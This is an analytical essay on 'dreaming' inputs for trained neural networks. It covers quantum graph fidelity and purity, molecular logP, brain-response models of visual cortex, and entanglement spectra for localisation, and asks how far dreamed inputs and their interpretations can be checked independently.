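The restriction removes few graphs for GHZ fidelity but is much stricter for average purity. By symmetry, random graphs have an average GHZ fidelity of only 1/16, so at most one in eight can exceed 0.5, but those are the ones a network could have copied. The purity is at least 0.5 when one photon is separated from the other three, and at least 0.25 when the photons are divided two and two. Averaged over the four divisions of the first kind and the three of the second, it is at least 0.39. All the training examples for purity therefore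 lie between 0.39 and 0.5, and none of them is a weakly entangled state.

The researchers then dreamed new graphs by changing the 24 edge weights to raise each network's output. At each step they reconstructed the quantum state from the graph and calculated the property's true value. In the examples they show, this value rose steadily towards the maximum. They repeated the procedure for each property, starting from 1,000 different graphs, and most of the dreamed graphs had true values above any in the training data.

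This is much better evidence than a recognisable picture. A fooling image would have failed the test, because its true property would have stayed low while the network's output rose. Jaouni and colleagues infer that the network relies on physical insight rather than memorised examples. The results rule out copying the best examples, but "physical insight" is a stronger claim. The properties change smoothly with the weights, so a network that fits them accurately below 0.5 has a gradient that points towards higher values. Following that gradient may lead well past 0.5 even if the network has learned nothing more general.

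Some dreams succeeded better than others, with the true purities clustered in a narrow range and the fidelities much more spread out. Jaouni and colleagues explain that many different states have high purity but only one has the maximum GHZ fidelity. This makes the fidelity targets harder to reach, but it does not show why some runs were less successful. The optimisation may have stopped at a local maximum, or the network's output may have kept rising after the true fidelity had stopped rising.

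The network's output also rose far above 1, the maximum for a fidelity or purity, because the edge weights grew without limit. Multiplying all 24 weights by a factor t multiplies every amplitude by t² but leaves the normalised state and its fidelity unchanged. The output of a ReLU network, however, eventually grows in proportion to t, as it does for the localisation classifier. The network had therefore not learned to ignore the overall scale, at least outside its training range. The dreamed graphs were still useful because the researchers normalised the states afterwards, but the network's output was not a reliable measure of how good they were.

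### Correct predictions and correct readings

Recomputing a property tests whether the network's output is correct for the dreamed input, but it does not test a person's explanation of how the network produced that output, such as the 2017 abstract's claim about power laws.

From changes in selected graphs, Jaouni and colleagues also concluded that their GHZ network builds perfect matchings for |0000⟩ and |1111⟩, and removes unwanted terms by shrinking their edges or adding negative matchings. These strategies are sensible, but a network can change its input in this way without having a general rule about cancellation.

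We can test this interpretation by changing only the relevant feature. In the first graph of the table, adding a matching with a product of −1 for the term |0011⟩ raises the fidelity from 0.50 to 0.67, while adding one with a product of +1 doubles the unwanted term and lowers the fidelity to 0.29. If the network has learned about cancellation, its output should move in opposite directions for the two changes. If it responds only to the size of the weights, it would not distinguish them. The network's low error on random graphs, which contain weights of both signs, suggests that it would distinguish them. A direct test would still be useful, because the drawings of the dreamed graphs leave out the weaker edges, which may matter in combination.

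The claims about hidden layers are harder to check. The researchers dreamed 20 graphs for each hidden neuron in three networks trained on the GHZ fidelity, which had 4, 10 and 26 hidden layers. They averaged the strength p of each of the 48 possible perfect matchings over the 20 dreams and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The average entropy per layer started at a peak, dropped to its lowest values in the early layers, and then rose gradually towards the output. Jaouni and colleagues take this to mean that early layers recognise simple structures and deeper layers recognise complicated ones, as in image networks.

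Part of this pattern may arise because H was calculated after averaging the 20 dreams, so it also depends on how much they differ. Suppose the matching strengths add up to 1. If each dream contains a single, different matching, H is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If every dream contains the same four matchings in equal shares, H is only 2 bits, although each graph is more complicated. The rise in deeper layers could therefore mean that their neurons respond to a greater variety of simple structures. This would fit the paper's finding that different starting graphs often led to different dreams for the same neuron.

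The initial peak does not fit the account that simple features come first, and the paper does not explain it. It may come from the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each step of gradient descent so that inputs with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. A first-layer neuron has a constant gradient while it is active, so all 24 edge weights end up about equally large. All 48 matchings then have equal shares, which gives the highest possible entropy, 5.6 bits, whatever the neuron has learned.

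The abstract of the 2024 paper adds that the deeper layers can identify "even quantum entanglement", whereas a shorter conference abstract for *Deep quantum graph dreaming* mentions only complex quantum structures. The entropy is not evidence of entanglement, because it is at its maximum when all 24 weights are equal, even though each photon is then independently in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and the photons are not entangled. Recomputation cannot test the claim either, because a hidden neuron was never trained to predict a physical quantity, so there is no true value to compare with its output.

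The results are easier to interpret in an example from chemistry. In *Deep Molecular Dreaming*, Shen, Krenn and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict logP, a measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in fat than in water. The training values came from RDKit, a program that calculates logP from a molecule's structure. They used a notation in which every string of symbols represents a valid molecule, so dreaming could not produce an impossible one.

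| Molecules | Lowest logP | Mean | Highest logP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 | −2.12 | 0.36 | 3.22 |
| Dreamed towards +3 | −1.18 | 1.52 | 4.29 |
| Dreamed towards −3 | −3.10 | −0.29 | 1.81 |

The averages moved towards the targets but fell far short of them. The values for the dreamed molecules also appear to come from RDKit, though the paper does not say so explicitly. The researchers noticed that dreams towards low logP often added nitrogen atoms, and concluded that the network associates nitrogen with low logP. A chemist could easily test this by adding one nitrogen atom to many ordinary molecules and comparing the change in the network's prediction with the change in RDKit's value. As a first step, Shen and colleagues show the logP before and after nitrogen was added for a few of the simplest molecules.

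### Models of the brain and real brains

Neuroscientists can check dreamed inputs even more directly. They train a model to predict how part of the brain responds to images, dream an image that should produce a strong response, and show it to an animal or a person.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of the brain model mentioned earlier, stops before that last step. It compares dreamed images with what neuroscientists already know about seven visual areas. For each area, the researchers raised the predicted response relative to the rest of the cortex, using the same settings and five random starts.

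Images for the first four areas in the visual hierarchy, V1 to V4, progressed from small oriented edges to larger curves, as expected. Images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for MT, an area that responds to motion, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the optimiser could only change a still picture. Images for an area that responds to places were less clear. They consistently contained straight lines but did not look like buildings or landscapes, and the researchers declined to interpret them further.

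The optimised images did not cleanly separate neighbouring areas. For the image optimised for V3, the model predicted a response of 0.18 in V3 but 0.25 in V4. A researcher who saw only the image might have described it as showing what V3 responds to most strongly, without knowing that the model predicts a stronger response to it in V4.

For the face area, the image with the highest predicted response was not the one that looked most like a face. Colour images reached almost the same predicted response as grey ones (0.343 compared with 0.339), but partly through fine texture unrelated to faces. The study therefore recommends choosing representative images by inspection instead of by activation. This is reasonable for illustrations but risky for a test, because someone who expects a face will choose the image that looks most like one. In the study's figure, one of the five face-area images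 is a replacement, the clearest face the method had produced. The replacement makes the agreement look better than it was, but the result does not depend on it, because the other four images also have facial features.

The study therefore tests whether the images can be interpreted correctly, judged against existing knowledge. It does not test whether the predicted responses are correct, because nobody showed the images to a person in a scanner. The researchers acknowledge that claims about the brain would require such scans.

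Experiments on macaques had already checked dreamed images independently. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network to design images for chosen recording sites in V4. The sites responded more strongly to these images than they do to natural ones. The researchers could also control whole populations of V4 neurons to some extent independently, though they say the method is not yet perfect. An unnatural appearance alone therefore does not show that a dreamed image is an artefact of the model, because such an image can still have the predicted effect on a real brain.

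Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, tested dreamed images on people. They fitted a model to brain scans of people watching two hours of film clips, dreamed images for five visual areas, and showed the images to two of the participants. Four of the five areas responded more strongly to images designed for them than to images designed for the other areas. The difference was statistically significant in three areas for the first participant, but only in the face area for the second. Images based on the average of four people also worked on four others, with significant differences in three areas.

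These comparisons are between dreamed images, so they show that the images are selective, but not that they excite an area more than photographs do. Brain scans are also noisy and average over many neurons, which may explain why the effects were less consistent than expected from the macaque recordings.

Even a successful experiment of this kind doesn't settle how to interpret the dreamed image. Cowley (2023) trained a model that predicts V4 responses about 50% more accurately than earlier ones, and asks whether such models merely replace one complicated system with another. If an image excites a neuron as predicted, the model is right about that image, but the image may combine edges, colours and textures, and the neuron may need only one of them. Interpretation can also depend on how the model was built. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area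 V4* (Willeke and Restivo, 2026) used dreamed images to study how V4 neurons fall into groups. Reviewers found the evidence generally solid but asked for more controls, partly to find out how far the results depended on modelling choices.

### Does any quantum state have the dreamed spectrum?

An independent check is harder to define for the localisation classifier, because a single entanglement spectrum does not determine the disorder strength of the chain it came from, whereas a graph does determine its fidelity. One can still ask whether a dreamed spectrum could belong to a quantum state of the chain and, if so, whether that state is localised.

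If any quantum state will do, almost every dreamed spectrum passes. The 2017 inputs for 18 spins have 63 entries, which correspond to 63 eigenvalues λ_k. Choose 63 different arrangements a_k of the left half with four up spins, and 63 arrangements b_k of the right half with five. The state

|Ψ⟩ = Σ_k √λ_k |a_k⟩|b_k⟩ + remainder

then has exactly these eigenvalues in the list that the network receives. The remainder takes up any missing weight and uses arrangements with a different number of up spins in the left half, so it belongs to another list. The only requirement is that the 63 eigenvalues add up to no more than 1. If they add up to more, adding the logarithm of their sum to every entry corrects this, so passing the test says very little.

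A more useful test is whether the dreamed spectrum belongs to an energy eigenstate of the random-field chain, as all the training spectra did. For 18 spins it almost certainly does not, at least not exactly. When the total spin is fixed, only differences between the 18 fields matter, which leaves 17 adjustable numbers. Varying 17 numbers cannot produce every possible list of 63 entries, so nearly all such lists belong to no eigenstate, even if they look physical. This argument fails for 12 spins, because the input has only 10 entries and there are 11 adjustable numbers.

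One could measure the distance from a dreamed spectrum to the nearest of many real spectra, and compare it with the same distance for real spectra from new disorder realisations. If the dreamed spectrum is no farther from the data than a new real spectrum would be, it is a plausible eigenstate spectrum. Many of the 2017 dreams would probably fail this test because they had the wrong scale. One could then rescale each spectrum and repeat the comparison to see whether the dreams have a realistic shape.

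Another option is to dream the fields instead of the spectrum. The optimiser would change the fields h_r, recalculate the eigenstate and its spectrum, and follow whichever changes raise the network's MBL score. Every dreamed spectrum would then belong to a real eigenstate, just as every string in the molecular experiment corresponded to a valid molecule. With 12 spins there are only 924 states, so repeated diagonalisation would take little compute. The average size of the fields would have to stay fixed, because otherwise the optimiser could simply increase the disorder, which would be expected to localise the state anyway.

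The gap ratio r of nearby levels could then provide an independent check. If r moved towards its localised value of 0.386 as the MBL score rose, the network's prediction would be right for the dreamed state. This would still not show that the network was detecting a power law, because a network that detected only steepness would lead the optimiser to the same states.
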